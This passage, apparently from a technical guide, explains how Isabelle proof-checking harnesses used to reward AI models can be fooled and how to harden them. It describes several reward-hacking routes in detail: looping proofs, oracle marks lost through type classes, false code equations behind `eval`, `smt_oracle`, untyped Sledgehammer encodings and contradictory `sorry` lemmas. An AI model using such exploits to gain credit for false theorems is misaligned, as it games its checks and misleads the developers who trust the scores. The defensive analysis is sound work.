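To get answers quickly, a harness may use the Isabelle server, which gives other programs access to the editor's machinery. The server immediately replies to a long-running command with `OK` and a task number, according to Isabelle's *Theory Server*. This `OK` means only that the task has started. The result comes later, as `FINISHED` or `FAILED`.

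The server can also report the status of each theory. One of the fields in this report is named `ok`, and the manual defines it as an abbreviation for "`failed` = 0", where `failed` is the number of commands that have failed. Before Isabelle has processed the first command, that number is zero, so `ok` is true. It is also true for a theory like the student's, in which one proof runs forever and the rest succeed. A harness should therefore accept a theory only if all of these conditions hold:

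```
failed = 0
unprocessed = 0
running = 0
canceled = false
consolidated = true
```

The `unprocessed` field counts the commands that Isabelle has not started, and `running` counts those it has started but not finished. `canceled` is true if something, such as a lack of memory, interrupted a command. `consolidated` becomes true when Isabelle has gone through the theory's outer structure and checked the final `end`, so it stays false if the theory breaks off early.

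Users can also run Isabelle's ML process directly, with `isabelle ML_process` or `isabelle console`. Wenzel (2025), in *The Isabelle System Manual*, advises against this for ordinary work, because the process lacks the session context that messages to the editor require, and recommends the two build commands instead. `ML_process` exits with code 1 if the ML code passed to it raises an error. But a failed task raises no error until something joins it, so an exit code of 0 does not guarantee that all proofs succeeded. Older harnesses may use this process under its former name, `isabelle process`, with the option `-T` to load a single theory. Makarius notes that Isabelle2025-1 removed this option, so developers of those harnesses will have to switch to `process_theories`.

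### Reading the result correctly

In Weisberger's example, Isabelle printed the theorem, returned it when asked, left no part of the goal open, and reported no error on the last command. These signs look like success to a person, but they are not evidence of a proof, and a harness that checked any or all of them would have rewarded *n* = Suc *n*. A lookup by name exposes `oops`, but it helps here only if the harness has first joined all the proofs.

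The harness has to collect errors from every command, including those in helper lemmas. Counting failed commands is safer than searching the output for the word "error". Wenzel describes an older editor interface, Proof General, that judged success from the prover's messages. It had trouble when a successful command printed a strong warning that looked like an error, and developers of proof tools had to print errors only when the whole command was certain to fail. The newer design separates messages from command failure, so either can occur without the other.

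Collecting errors would have caught Weisberger's theorem but not the student's lemma, so the harness also has to wait until every task has ended. It must count an attempt that reaches the time limit as a failure. If it stops waiting after a minute, finds no errors and gives a reward, any proof that loops will earn one, whatever the statement. A model can discover this by accident, because searches on hard statements often run out of time. Counting timeouts as failures rejects some correct but slow proofs, which the harness can run again with a higher limit.

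Developers who check many attempts together to save time may also reward proofs that Isabelle has not finished checking. Suppose they put 100 attempts into one session, each in its own theory, and one of them loops. The time limit covers the whole session, so the build fails for all 100. They might then use `isabelle build_log`, which can print the stored errors of a failed build theory by theory, and reward the attempts that have none. But when Isabelle cancels a batch build, it prints only the failures it has encountered so far, so an attempt without an error may be correct or may not have been fully checked. The command also does not compare the stored messages with the current files, so they can come from an earlier build. Developers can use the log to find attempts that certainly failed, but they have to build the others again, preferably each in its own session.

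## Oracles and proof by running compiled code

Isabelle can finish every proof in a session without `sorry` and still store theorems that the kernel did not derive. It lets users run a compiled program and take its answer as a theorem, through the same oracle mechanism that `sorry` uses. Users usually do this for speed, because some proofs depend on a long calculation that a compiled program can carry out much faster than the kernel can check it step by step. A normal batch build accepts theorems proved this way, even though it rejects `sorry`.

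### Registering an oracle

A user registers an oracle with the command `oracle`, followed by a name and an ML function. The function can take any input but has to return a well-formed proposition, which in ML is a value of type `cterm`. Isabelle converts it into a function that returns a theorem:

```
'a -> cterm     becomes     'a -> thm
```

The Isabelle reference manual likens an oracle to an infinite set of axioms and warns that "there is no internal check of the correctness of the results". Users have to judge whether the oracle's function is reliable and check the translation between Isabelle's logic and whatever the function works with. The manual lists this translation as another typical source of errors.

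The kernel does keep a record of each use. If *O*(*t*) is the set of oracle marks on a theorem *t*, the record works like this:

- An oracle *o* creates a theorem with *O*(*t*) = {*o*}.
- An inference rule that derives *t* from *t*₁, …, *t*ₙ gives it *O*(*t*) = *O*(*t*₁) ∪ … ∪ *O*(*t*ₙ).

No rule removes a mark. In the following example, `eval` proves the first lemma by running a program:

```
lemma a: "42 / (12::rat) = 7 / 2"
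  by eval

lemma b: "7 / (2::rat) = 42 / 12"
  by (rule a[symmetric])

lemma c: "7 / (2::rat) = 42 / 12"
  by simp

thm_oracles b
thm_oracles c
```

The command `thm_oracles` lists an oracle for `b`, because its proof uses `a`, and none for `c`. Both `b` and `c` make the same true statement, so a mark shows how Isabelle obtained a theorem, not whether it is true. According to the release notes for Isabelle (2020), the command follows the full dependency graph, so it also finds an oracle that a proof uses only through a chain of other lemmas.

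### Gaps in the list of marks

Before the April 2020 release, a user could lose a mark by passing a theorem through a type class. A type class is a named set of assumptions about a type, such as the laws of addition, and a user who wants to add a type to the class has to prove that the assumptions hold for it. Members of the Isabelle mailing list discussed the problem in July 2017, and Ken Kubota posted a full example there. It has four steps:

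1. A lemma states that 1 + 1 equals 3 and also does not equal 3. Its proof is `sorry`.
2. A new type class has this contradiction as its assumption.
3. The file adds the natural numbers to the class and cites the fake lemma as the proof.
4. The file reads the assumption back out of the class, as a theorem about natural numbers, and derives `False` from it.

Kubota's file also contained a small program that looked for the `skip_proof` mark, and it found none on the theorem from step 4. Isabelle2020 fixed this, and marks now pass through type classes as well. A harness that runs an older release, perhaps because its benchmark dates from that period, can't rely on `thm_oracles` to find every `sorry`.

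Isabelle records the exact proposition that `sorry` assumed only if a separate setting makes it store at least a minimal amount of proof information. Otherwise, the list gives a harness the oracle's name but doesn't show whether the oracle supplied a harmless fact about fractions or the whole theorem. The list also omits added axioms, because they are not oracles.

A model that can put ML code into a theory can register an oracle under any name, so a harness that looks only for `skip_proof` will miss it. A safer harness rejects every oracle not on a short list of permitted ones and compares full names, including the theory that registered the oracle.

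### One calculation, three methods

Isabelle has three proof methods for goals that a calculation can settle: `code_simp`, `normalization` and `eval`. All three start from code equations, which are theorems that specify how to compute a function and are used by Isabelle's code generator. The code generator's main purpose is to turn definitions into programs in Standard ML, OCaml, Haskell or Scala, as Haftmann (2025) explains in *Code generation from Isabelle/HOL theories*.

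The goal 42 / 12 = 7 / 2 comes from *Further issues*, an older chapter of the Isabelle manual. The code equations for rational numbers represent each number as a pair of integers in lowest terms. Dividing both parts of (42, 12) by their greatest common divisor, 6, gives (7, 2). The right side is already (7, 2), so the goal reduces to `True`.

With `by code_simp`, the simplifier does this calculation by rewriting expressions with the code equations. Each rewrite goes through the kernel, so the method adds no oracle mark, but the new theorem inherits any mark the equations already have.

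With `by normalization`, compiled ML functions do most of the work. Aehlig, Haftmann and Nipkow (2012), in *A compiled implementation of normalisation by evaluation*, describe the original design:

1. Isabelle drops the types from the goal and translates each code equation into a clause of an ML function.
2. The ML compiler inside the running prover compiles these functions, and Isabelle runs them on the goal.
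3. Isabelle translates the result back into a logical expression, here `True`, and reconstructs its types.
4. An oracle returns the theorem that the goal equals `True`.

Each ML function also has a default clause, which leaves an expression unchanged when no equation applies, so the method can calculate with unknowns. For example, it can prove that reversing the list [*a*, *b*, *c*] gives [*c*, *b*, *a*] for any *a*, *b* and *c*.

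Aehlig, Nipkow and Haftmann (2025) name this oracle `normalization_by_evaluation` in the current source file, *Tools/nbe.ML*. The file registers a second oracle, `triv_of_class`, for goals about an unknown type, where the evaluator may assume without proof that the type belongs to certain simple type classes. The goal about 42 / 12 involves only rational numbers, so it gets only the first oracle's mark.

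With `by eval`, the code generator produces an ordinary ML program that calculates with ML's own integers. This is usually the fastest method, but it can't handle unknowns. According to *Evaluation*, a newer chapter of Isabelle's manual, the setup that translates ML results back into logical expressions is too easy to reconfigure to be trusted. `eval` avoids this translation by accepting only an answer of true or false. If the answer is true, the code generator's evaluation oracle creates the theorem. If the program stops because some function is incomplete, the result is only the theorem that the goal equals itself, and the proof fails. Lean's counterpart is `native_decide`.

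| Method | What does the calculation | What users must trust besides the kernel | Oracle mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| `code_simp` | The simplifier, through kernel rules | Nothing | None of its own |
| `normalization` | ML functions that work on encoded logical expressions | Code equations, translation into ML and back, ML compiler | `normalization_by_evaluation`, sometimes also `triv_of_class` |
| `eval` | An ordinary ML program | Code equations, code generator, translation tables, ML compiler | The code generator's evaluation oracle |

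### Code equations and translation tables

Users can replace a function's code equations, often with good reason. *Computing huge Fibonacci numbers, by proof and by code* (Paulson, 2025) starts from the textbook definition, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. When run, this definition recomputes the same numbers many times, and the 44th took about ten seconds even with compiled code. Paulson proved that a simple loop that tracks two neighboring numbers gives the same results, and declared this theorem as the new code equation. With it, the 200th number took 0.1 seconds.

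Giving a function a new code equation is safe as long as the equation has a real proof, but Isabelle also accepts a proof that ends in `sorry`. In a report about a program that ran forever, Andreas Lochbihler defined a function that always returns 0, gave it a more complicated code equation with `sorry` as the proof, and had the evaluator run it. The equation was true, but Isabelle had not checked it.

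A theorem proved by evaluation does not record a `sorry` used to prove its code equations. In the source file, the oracle behind `normalization` receives a compiled program and a goal, but not the theorems from which Isabelle made the program, so their oracle marks can't pass to the new theorem. The same applies to `eval`. Suppose an interactive harness rejects `skip_proof`, the oracle behind `sorry`, but permits the evaluation oracles because many honest proofs use them. A model can state a false code equation, end its proof with `sorry`, and prove its target by evaluation. `thm_oracles` then lists only the permitted oracle for the target. To catch this, the harness would have to check the code equations too. With `code_simp`, the `skip_proof` mark would reach the target as it does in an ordinary proof.

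`eval` also depends on tables that translate some functions and types into the target language, for example addition in the logic into addition in ML. The tables make programs faster, and users can add entries, though the manual warns them not to do so "frivolously". If an entry translated addition as subtraction, the program would compute 5 + 3 as 2, and `eval` would prove 5 + 3 = 2. Since `eval` uses the tables and equations in force at that point in the theory, a model that can write text before the proof can change them.

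Even without such changes, users have to trust the code generator. Paulson writes that its translation is "obviously correct" because it maps like to like, but that nobody has verified it and purists prefer to avoid it. Researchers have built a verified compiler from Isabelle/HOL programs to the language CakeML, but `eval` does not use it.

### The right-shift error in Poly/ML

Isabelle users already trust the ML compiler Poly/ML, because it compiles the kernel. Aehlig, Haftmann and Nipkow concluded in *A Compiled Implementation of Normalization by Evaluation*, an earlier version of their paper, that evaluation does not extend the trusted base if the same compiler also compiles the code being evaluated. An error that Isabelle's developers dealt with in December 2025 shows a weakness in this argument.

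The error was in Poly/ML's right shift for large integers. Shifting an integer right by *k* places divides it by 2*ᵏ* and rounds down, so shifting 20 by 2 places gives 5. The fourth release candidate for Isabelle2025-1, on 8 December, included a repaired version of Poly/ML. Makarius (2025), in *Release Candidates for Isabelle2025-1*, calls the problem serious and says it was relevant to code generation with Standard ML as the target. The candidate also included extra checks that shifts now worked, which the developers removed before the final release.

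A compiler error like this can easily lead to a false theorem. If the compiled program shifted 20 by 2 places and got 4, `eval` would prove that the answer is 4, even if the code equations and the translation were correct. The same compiler could still be good enough for the kernel, which compares and combines formulas and has little need to shift large integers.

The timing could have made the damage worse. According to the release notes in Isabelle (2026), Isabelle2025-1 also made `Code_Target_Bit_Shifts`, a theory that translates shifts in the logic into the target language's own shifts, part of the standard library. Users previously had to import it but now get it by default. Makarius mentions no false theorem resulting from the error, and the repair came before the final release.

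### False theorems through `normalization`

A fault in `normalization` itself did get into official releases. According to the same release notes, the method "could yield false positives due to incomplete handling of polymorphism", and Isabelle2025-1 corrects this. A false positive of a proof method is a false theorem, which a user can then use to prove `False`.

Polymorphism lets one constant or function have many types. The empty list, for example, can be a list of numbers or a list of truth values. The original evaluator dropped types before calculating and reconstructed them afterwards, which its designers knew was delicate. In an example from Aehlig and colleagues, a function *f* is applied to the identity function on truth values. After evaluation, Isabelle might reconstruct this as *f* applied to the identity function on an arbitrary type, which is a different statement. The method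 therefore accepts a result only if the reconstruction introduces no new type variables. In an old report, Lochbihler describes a related problem with machine words, whose type includes their length. After normalization, each word in the goal had a fresh type variable, so its length was lost.

The safeguard doesn't help if types matter during the calculation. Suppose a constant *size* gives the number of values that a type has. It is 2 for `bool`, which contains `True` and `False`, and 1 for `unit`, which has a single value. The statement

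*size*(`bool`) = *size*(`unit`)

is therefore false. Now suppose the evaluator has no equation for computing *size*, so it leaves both sides alone. Without their types they look identical:

*size* = *size*

The evaluator has a rule that anything equals itself, so it reduces the statement to `True`. `True` contains no type variables, so the safeguard accepts the result. According to the 2012 paper, the condition always holds when an expression evaluates to `True`, the case that matters for a proof.

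This example is an illustration, but the source code suggests that the real fault was similar. The 2014 version of *Tools/nbe.ML* (Aehlig, Nipkow and Haftmann, 2014) stores a constant as a number with a list of arguments. The July 2025 version also stores the constant's types, and the function that decides whether two values are the same now compares those types, so *size* for `bool` and *size* for `unit` are different values.

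Aehlig and Nipkow (2008), in *Normalization by Evaluation*, gave the method a formal correctness proof in Isabelle, showing that the result of a successful evaluation is equivalent to the input. But constants in their model of the evaluator have names and no types, so the proof could be correct and still not cover the conversion between typed and untyped expressions.

The developers had corrected the fault by 30 July 2025, when wenzelm edited the note about the correction (*tuned NEWS*, 2025). The correction reached most users in December with Isabelle2025-1, so the March release, Isabelle2025, presumably still has the fault. Isabelle2025-1 accepted `sorry` in batch builds, so Isabelle2025-2 is the first release with neither problem.

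### Does it matter that the kernel was sound?

The false theorems proved with `normalization` came from an oracle, and Isabelle marked each one as depending on it. The kernel's rules were sound, so the fault did not affect proofs that use no oracles, which is an advantage of the LCF approach.

The distinction helps a harness only if the harness checks the marks. A harness that relies on the exit status of `isabelle build` would have rewarded a false theorem proved by `normalization`, even with `quick_and_dirty` off and every proof finished. A harness that checks the marks but permits this oracle would have done the same. In both cases the reward *r* is 1 and the real value *v* is 0, as with a faulty kernel.

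A model may still find such an obscure fault. People rarely try to prove that two types of different sizes have the same size, but a model in training makes many strange attempts. Kumar had AI assistance with the false Lean disproof of the Collatz conjecture, according to the Lean developers' account, which skybrian quotes in the Tildes post *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

The simplest policy is to reject any proof with an oracle mark. This is little hindrance for many problems. Paulson used the simplifier to compute the 200th Fibonacci number with the loop, which took 0.7 seconds and no oracle. Larger calculations may be infeasible without compiled code, and the policy would reject some honest solutions on a benchmark whose reference proofs use `eval`. The benchmark's developers can first try replacing `eval` with `code_simp` and allowing more time. If that is still too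 slow, they can permit `eval` for those problems, but they should fix the code equations and translation tables in advance and reject any answer that changes them. They would still be trusting the code generator and the compiler.

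## Sledgehammer, external provers and SMT proof replay

Isabelle can also use the results of outside programs without trusting them. Sledgehammer sends a goal to automatic theorem provers, which search for proofs without human guidance, and turns a successful answer into an ordinary Isabelle proof. The kernel checks that proof, so a wrong answer normally leads to an error message instead of a false theorem. A harness loses this protection if it rewards the outside prover's answer instead of the checked proof, or if someone switches on an option that makes Isabelle accept the answer unchecked.

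### One goal from start to finish

Blanchette (2025), in *Hammering Away*, the manual for Sledgehammer, begins with a lemma about lists that have one element:

```
lemma "[a] = [b] ⟹ a = b"
  sledgehammer
```

The command `sledgehammer` only asks for suggestions. It leaves the goal open, and somebody has to put a suggested proof into the text afterwards.

Sledgehammer starts by choosing facts, because Isabelle's libraries contain far more theorems than an outside prover can handle at once. One filter, MePo, scores each fact by the constants it shares with the goal, giving extra weight to unusual constants, and then looks for facts related to those it has already picked. Another filter, MaSh, uses machine learning and considers which facts earlier proofs used. By default Sledgehammer combines the two and passes on about 50 to 1,000 facts, depending on the prover. For this lemma the important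 fact is `list.inject`, which states that two nonempty lists are equal exactly when their first elements are equal and the rest of the lists are equal.

Most of the outside provers work in first-order logic, where variables stand for individual objects but not for functions. Sledgehammer therefore translates the facts and the goal into this simpler logic. It also negates the goal, because the provers work by looking for a contradiction. Simplified, the problem looks like this:

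```
cons(x, xs) = cons(y, ys)  ⟷  x = y ∧ xs = ys
cons(a, nil) = cons(b, nil)
a ≠ b
```

Sledgehammer runs several provers on this in parallel, for 30 seconds by default. Some, such as E and Vampire, specialize in pure logic. Others, such as cvc5 and Z3, are SMT solvers, which also have built-in procedures for arithmetic and similar subjects. Here the first two lines imply *a* = *b*, which contradicts the third.

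At this stage Sledgehammer requests a contradictory set of statements, preferably a small one, from each successful prover rather than a full proof, according to Lachnitt, Fleury and colleagues in *Improving the SMT Proof Reconstruction Pipeline in Isabelle/HOL*. Provers often use more facts than the proof requires, so Sledgehammer then tries smaller and smaller subsets.

With the remaining facts, it tries out Isabelle's own proof methods, each for up to one second. The manual calls this preplaying. For the list lemma it prints several suggestions like this one:

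```
e: Try this: by simp (0.3 ms)
```

The user clicks the suggestion, and `by simp` replaces the call to Sledgehammer. A later batch build runs only `simp` and doesn't need E.

On harder goals, Sledgehammer often suggests a call to `metis` with the facts the outside prover used, for example `by (metis list.inject)`. Metis is a smaller automatic prover inside Isabelle, and each of its inferences goes through the kernel. It has to find the proof again, but with a handful of facts instead of hundreds. If the built-in methods fail, Sledgehammer tries the `smt` method, which calls an SMT solver again, this time to get a detailed proof. If it still has no working one-line proof, it can try to write an Isar proof with several steps, a feature Blanchette describes as experimental.

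Suppose a bug in E makes it report a proof of 0 = 1 from `list.inject`. Sledgehammer can at most suggest `by (metis list.inject)`, and `metis` will fail or run out of time because no such proof exists. E's answer served only as a hint about which facts to try. The abstract of *Three Years of Experience with Sledgehammer* (2012) says the tool's output "cannot be trusted, but it does not need to be trusted".

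Replay can also fail when the external prover's answer is correct. In principle, `metis` will eventually find any proof in first-order logic with equality, but it may take too long to be practical, leaving the user with a goal that is probably true but unproved.

### Why some translations are unsound

Isabelle's logic has types, which plain first-order logic lacks. If Sledgehammer drops the types to keep the problem small, it can turn a true fact into a false one.

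The type `unit` has a single value, written `()`, so Isabelle has a theorem that *x* = for every *x* of type `unit`. Without the type, this becomes

*x* = for every *x*

From this a prover can derive 0 = and 1 =, and therefore 0 = 1. If the selected facts also include 0 ≠ 1, it has a contradiction and can "prove" any goal. One way to avoid this is to add a guard, a condition that states the type:

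*g*(`unit`, *x*) ⟶ *x* =

The prover can now apply the fact to 0 only if it first shows that 0 has type `unit`, which it cannot do. The guards make the formulas longer and the search slower. Some encodings listed in the manual leave out this type information for speed, and Blanchette labels them unsound.

An unsound encoding does not make the kernel unsound. To rebuild the false proof in Isabelle, `metis` would have to instantiate a variable of type `unit` with the number 0, and the kernel's instantiation rule raises an exception because the types don't match. `metis` uses an unsound encoding by default because it is faster. If the resulting proof fails, `metis` can try again with full type information.

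But the false proof wastes time, because Sledgehammer has to reduce its facts and try to rebuild it, and the prover may have stopped before it found a real proof. In *Sledgehammer*, Paulson (2022) calls the unsound translation the original tool's greatest flaw, because it regularly returned "proofs" that users could not run. A group in Munich later developed efficient sound translations, and Paulson writes that the unsoundness is now completely gone. The June 2019 manual, *Hammering Away* (Blanchette, 2019), still had a section on how to tell whether a suggested proof is sound. By 2025 the manual no longer covered this. The default is now the most efficient sound encoding for each prover, though users can still choose an unsound one.

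### How `smt` replays a solver's proof

`metis` gets a list of facts and has to search for the proof itself, whereas `smt` gets a proof certificate, a file listing the solver's steps, and rebuilds each step in Isabelle. The extra detail helps because the solver may have used long arithmetic arguments that `metis` could not find again.

Take the lemma *a* = *b* ⟹ *f a* = *f b*. A certificate for it could contain four steps:

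| Step | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | *a* = *b* | Assumption of the lemma |
| 2 | *f a* ≠ *f b* | Negated conclusion |
| 3 | *a* ≠ *b* or *f a* = *f b* | Equal arguments give equal results |
| 4 | Contradiction | Steps 1, 2 and 3 together |

Isabelle first checks that the assumptions in steps 1 and 2 match what it sent to the solver. Otherwise a certificate could assume 0 = 1 and be flawless from there on. For each further step, Isabelle calls a small program written for the rule in question, which has to prove the step through the kernel. After step 4 Isabelle has the theorem

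*a* = *b*, *f a* ≠ *f b* ⊢ `False`

and ordinary logic turns this into the lemma. If a faulty solver had written *f a* = *f c* in step 3, the program for that rule would have found no proof, and `smt` would have failed.

Many of these programs rely on lemmas that Isabelle's developers proved in advance. The transitivity lemma in Isabelle's source has four versions, which cover different ways to write the two equations, such as *B* = *C* or *C* = *B*. Solvers don't always keep the two sides of an equation in the same order.

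*Fast LCF-style proof reconstruction for Z3*, by Böhme and Weber (2010), pioneered this kind of replay with the solver Z3. An earlier paper, *Proof Reconstruction for Z3 in Isabelle/HOL*, motivates it by noting that SMT solvers keep getting more complex, which gives reason to doubt their soundness, and that a certificate lets a different system check the result. Replay is difficult because Z3's certificates often skip a lot of reasoning in one step, which Isabelle has to fill in. Their format also has little documentation and some known bugs that Z3's developers do not plan to fix soon. According to Makarius, the release candidates for Isabelle2026 still included Z3 4.4.0, from 2015.

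veriT is a less powerful solver with more detailed certificates. Fleury and Schurr (2019), in *Reconstructing veriT Proofs in Isabelle/HOL*, added a first version of its replay to `smt`, and Isabelle2021 brought it to ordinary users, as *Alethe* (2021) describes. In 2021 Schurr, Fleury and Desharnais improved it with more detailed steps, which halved Sledgehammer's failure rate and cut checking time by 13%. veriT's certificate format, Alethe, has since become a separate standard with 103 rules. Two of these rules still allow a solver to leave a gap. One covers any step that fits no other rule, and the other introduces a true statement about integer inequalities without explaining why it is true.

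In 2025 Lachnitt and colleagues extended cvc5 to write certificates in the same format. They tested it on 5,000 goals from the Archive of Formal Proofs, with different numbers of facts for each goal. Each solver had five minutes per problem, and Isabelle had 20 minutes to replay each proof. The last column counts only problems that both solvers solved:

| Facts per goal | Solver | Problems solved | Proofs replayed | Average replay time |
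|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | cvc5 | 1,327 | 1,326 | 0.39 s |
| 16 | veriT | 1,305 | 1,295 | 0.13 s |
| 256 | cvc5 | 2,788 | 2,767 | 0.69 s |
| 256 | veriT | 2,564 | 2,536 | 0.21 s |
| 1,024 | cvc5 | 2,924 | 2,906 | 1.30 s |
| 1,024 | veriT | 2,607 | 2,560 | 0.33 s |

With 1,024 facts, Isabelle replayed 99.4% of cvc5's proofs and 98.2% of veriT's. The failures were often timeouts on steps with gaps or difficult arithmetic, so they are not evidence that the solvers had proved anything false.

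A second experiment used Sledgehammer itself on Isabelle's HOL library, with only ten seconds for each call to `smt`. Sledgehammer called `smt` 267 times, after simpler methods had failed. Replay worked for 257 of these goals with veriT, 243 with cvc5 and 119 with Z3. cvc5 solved four of the eight goals on which both veriT and Z3 had failed. It succeeded on fewer goals than veriT overall, probably because its proofs are longer and ten seconds was sometimes too short.

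This work took some time to reach users. In October 2025 Blanchette tried `smt (cvc5)` on the lemma about *f a* and *f b* in the development version of Isabelle, and got an error message that the certificate format was experimental. Paulson (2025), in *Architecture problem*, replied that he was pretty sure it would be in the next release. Makarius's notes on the third release candidate for Isabelle2026 mention `smt (cvc5)` as a proof method.

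Lachnitt and colleagues also built `check_smt`, a tool that takes a problem and a certificate from files and checks them in Isabelle. It could help score a model that writes certificates directly. But for testing, they cut certificates into pieces and fill the gaps with steps labeled "trust", which Isabelle skips. A harness based on this tool would have to reject every certificate with such a step.

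### Accepting the solver's answer with `smt_oracle`

The option `smt_oracle` turns replay off. When it is on and the solver reports a contradiction, Isabelle accepts the goal as a theorem.

The `smt_oracle` option is off by default in theories that import `Main`, so they use replay unless someone changes it. The default is easy to misread because Boehme sets the option to `true` in *HOL/Tools/SMT/smt_config.ML*, and the theory file that loads this code then sets it to `false`. In a comment in an older copy of the theory file, Boehme warns that without the change to `false` "the SMT solvers are fully trusted without additional checks". The command `smt_status` shows the current setting in reverse, so "With proofs: true" means that `smt_oracle` is off.

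According to Isabelle's *HOL/Tools/SMT/smt_solver.ML*, each solver has its own oracle, named after the solver, which ignores its input and always returns the theorem `False`. This works because `smt` has negated the goal and the solver has reported a contradiction, so Isabelle can derive the original goal from `False`. `thm_oracles` lists the oracle, but the proposition it supplied is `False` whether the goal is true or false, so the record can't be used to tell what the solver had to prove.

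Even with the option off, an older version of *HOL/Tools/SMT/smt_solver.ML* replayed a proof only if Isabelle had a replay program for the chosen solver. Otherwise it used the oracle. Anyone who runs an old release should prove a small lemma with each installed solver and check each lemma for oracle marks.

The oracle has legitimate uses. For example, an extension for floating-point arithmetic relied on it because Isabelle could not replay the floating-point proofs. But the Archive of Formal Proofs does not accept it. When Rodríguez Caballero asked on the Isabelle mailing list how to replace `smt` in a proof, Peter Lammich answered that `smt` was fine because it replays the proof in the kernel, and that only `smt_oracle` was ruled out.

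### Mistakes in using Sledgehammer for scoring

Sledgehammer prints "e found a proof..." before it tries to reconstruct the proof in Isabelle. A harness that rewards this message rewards a proof that the kernel hasn't checked. In Sledgehammer's test options, the outcome `some` means that it found a proof, and `some_preplayed` means that the proof also worked when Isabelle tried it.

With the default settings, external provers rarely report a proof of a false goal. But a model that writes the `sledgehammer` command can also set its options. If it chooses the encoding without types, a fact like the one about `unit` may be enough for a prover to report success on any goal. The harness should insert the suggested proof text into the theory and build it as it would any other proof, rather than rely on the prover's report.

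Someone might also switch on `smt_oracle` to save time by skipping proof replay. In measurements by Lachnitt and colleagues with 1,024 facts, cvc5 took about 1.8 seconds on average to solve a problem and Isabelle took 1.3 seconds to replay the proof, so skipping replay would save roughly two-fifths of the time. For veriT, the figures were 3.0 and 0.3 seconds, a saving of about a tenth.

With the oracle on, the harness would depend on the solver and on the translation. cvc5 (2024) notes that the benefits of the solver's built-in theories depend on translating every constant, type and operator correctly. Integer division is easy to get wrong. In Isabelle, −7 divided by −2 is 3, because `div` rounds down. In SMT-LIB, the standard language for SMT problems, it is 4, because the remainder cannot be negative. Isabelle's translation accounts for the difference, but one that did not would let the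 solver "prove" that the answer is 4. Replay would fail on that proof, but with the oracle on, Isabelle would accept it.

`smt_oracle` is a weaker exploit than `sorry`, which works for every statement. To exploit `smt_oracle`, a model has to find a statement on which the solver or the translation is wrong, though that may happen over millions of attempts. One line of theory text can turn the option on, so a harness should leave solver oracles off its list of permitted oracles.

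The third problem affects honest proofs. Sledgehammer's success depends on time limits, so a proof that takes 0.9 seconds to preplay on an idle computer may miss the one-second limit when 50 other attempts are running. The number of processor cores also affects which provers Sledgehammer runs and how it divides the time among them. MaSh saves what it learns to disk, so the order in which a harness runs a benchmark's problems can also change the result.

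Replay has time limits too, ten seconds per step in Boehme's file, and it can break when Isabelle changes. On 11 July 2025 Wenzel changed how Isabelle stores certain rules. Some proofs by `smt` then failed (thread *SMT reconstruction failures*, 2025), and Wenzel restored the old order ten days later. The Isabelle2026 candidates also had no version of Z3 for Linux on ARM processors, so a proof that calls Z3 could work on a developer's laptop and fail on a server. Until October 2017 the Archive of Formal Proofs did not allow `smt` because it depends on external tools that might stop working.

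All of this adds noise to the reward, though it doesn't produce false theorems, and it can make two models look different when the only difference was the machines they ran on. It helps to use Sledgehammer only while the model is searching, and to allow generous time limits when scoring final texts that contain `simp` or `metis` calls. If a text needs `smt`, the harness should use the same Isabelle version and solver every time.

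### Learning to leave the work to the hammer

Suppose a model proves a step 60% of the time when it writes the proof itself and 70% of the time when it calls Sledgehammer. If the reward depends only on finishing the proof, training will favor Sledgehammer. The model may come to call it for every goal, including ones it could have learned to prove itself. This is not a reward exploit by the definition used here, because the proofs are real, but the score then reflects Sledgehammer's ability as well as the model's.

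Some systems use Sledgehammer by design. *Thor* (2022) describes a language model trained on existing Isabelle proofs. Before training, the researchers tested which proof steps Sledgehammer could do and replaced them with a special marker. When the trained model produced the marker, the program called Sledgehammer. The researchers hoped that the model would learn when a call was likely to succeed. The replacement also meant that the model was not trained on how people had proved those steps.

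On PISA, a benchmark of theorems from Isabelle's libraries, the language model alone proved 39%. *Thor*, which combines the model with Sledgehammer, proved 57%, including 8.2% that neither could prove alone. So the model had learned to reach goals that Sledgehammer could prove, which Sledgehammer could not do by itself.

*Draft, Sketch, and Prove* (2022) gave Sledgehammer an even larger role. A language model turned an informal proof into a formal outline, and automatic tools, including Sledgehammer, had to fill in the steps. The method proved 39.3% of a set of competition problems. Without outlines, the automatic tools proved 20.9%, so the outlines added 18.4 percentage points. Someone who saw only the final score could easily credit all of it to the language model.

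*Magnushammer* (2023) replaced Sledgehammer's fact selection with a trained model. Using it inside Thor raised the success rate on PISA from 57% to 71%. This gain in the whole system's score came from a better hammer.

These results are several years old, and language models can now write many proofs that the models behind Thor could not. Sledgehammer has changed too. Makarius (2025), in *move from CVC4 to cvc5*, announced that Isabelle would include the newer solver, and Isabelle later gained the ability to replay cvc5's proofs. An old figure for Sledgehammer alone is therefore a poor baseline for a new model. Researchers need to measure it again, with the same Isabelle version, time limit and computers that they use for the model.

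Whether relying on the hammer is a fault also depends on the purpose. Desharnais recommends much the same routine to people: state a goal, try the automatic tools, and if they fail, look for an intermediate lemma that would help them. A model that does this well is useful to anyone who wants finished proofs. If the aim is to train or measure the model's own reasoning, developers can remove problems that Sledgehammer solves alone, penalize each call to it, or run part of the evaluation without it.

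### When the background facts are contradictory

Sledgehammer searches all the facts available in a theory, including any false ones. Suppose a benchmark file contains an old, false lemma that ends in `sorry`. A model may overlook it, but if the model calls Sledgehammer, the fact filter may select the lemma and the provers may find that it contradicts other facts. Sledgehammer then suggests a short proof that uses the lemma, and `metis` accepts it because the goal does follow from the facts. The model has learned only that calling Sledgehammer works, and nothing in its text looks suspicious, but the theorem has the `skip_proof` mark.

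With the `falsify` option, Sledgehammer can also check whether the goal would contradict the background facts if someone added it as a lemma. Sometimes the background facts already contradict each other, regardless of the goal. Blanchette gives a flawed axiom and a flawed lemma with `sorry` as typical causes. According to an earlier version of Isabelle's manual, Sledgehammer looked for both proofs and contradictions by default, but in the March 2025 manual the search for contradictions is off by default.

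Developers of a benchmark can therefore run a check like this on each file before they train a model on it:

```
lemma "False"
  sledgehammer (add: old_lemma)
```

If Sledgehammer returns a working proof, the facts it lists are contradictory, and the developers know which ones to examine. They should name the lemmas and axioms they doubt, as here, because the goal `False` gives the MePo filter almost no information for selecting facts. If Sledgehammer finds no proof, the facts may still be contradictory, since the provers could have run out of time or never received the conflicting facts.

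## Added axioms and unsound definitions

A theorem without an oracle mark can still be worthless, because the theory around it may have added a false assumption. Isabelle theories can introduce constants and types and add assumptions about them. The kernel applies valid inference rules to these assumptions whether or not they are true.

### What a theory can add

An Isabelle/HOL theory can extend the logic with these commands:

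- `definition` introduces a constant as a name for an existing expression, for example `double n = n + n`.
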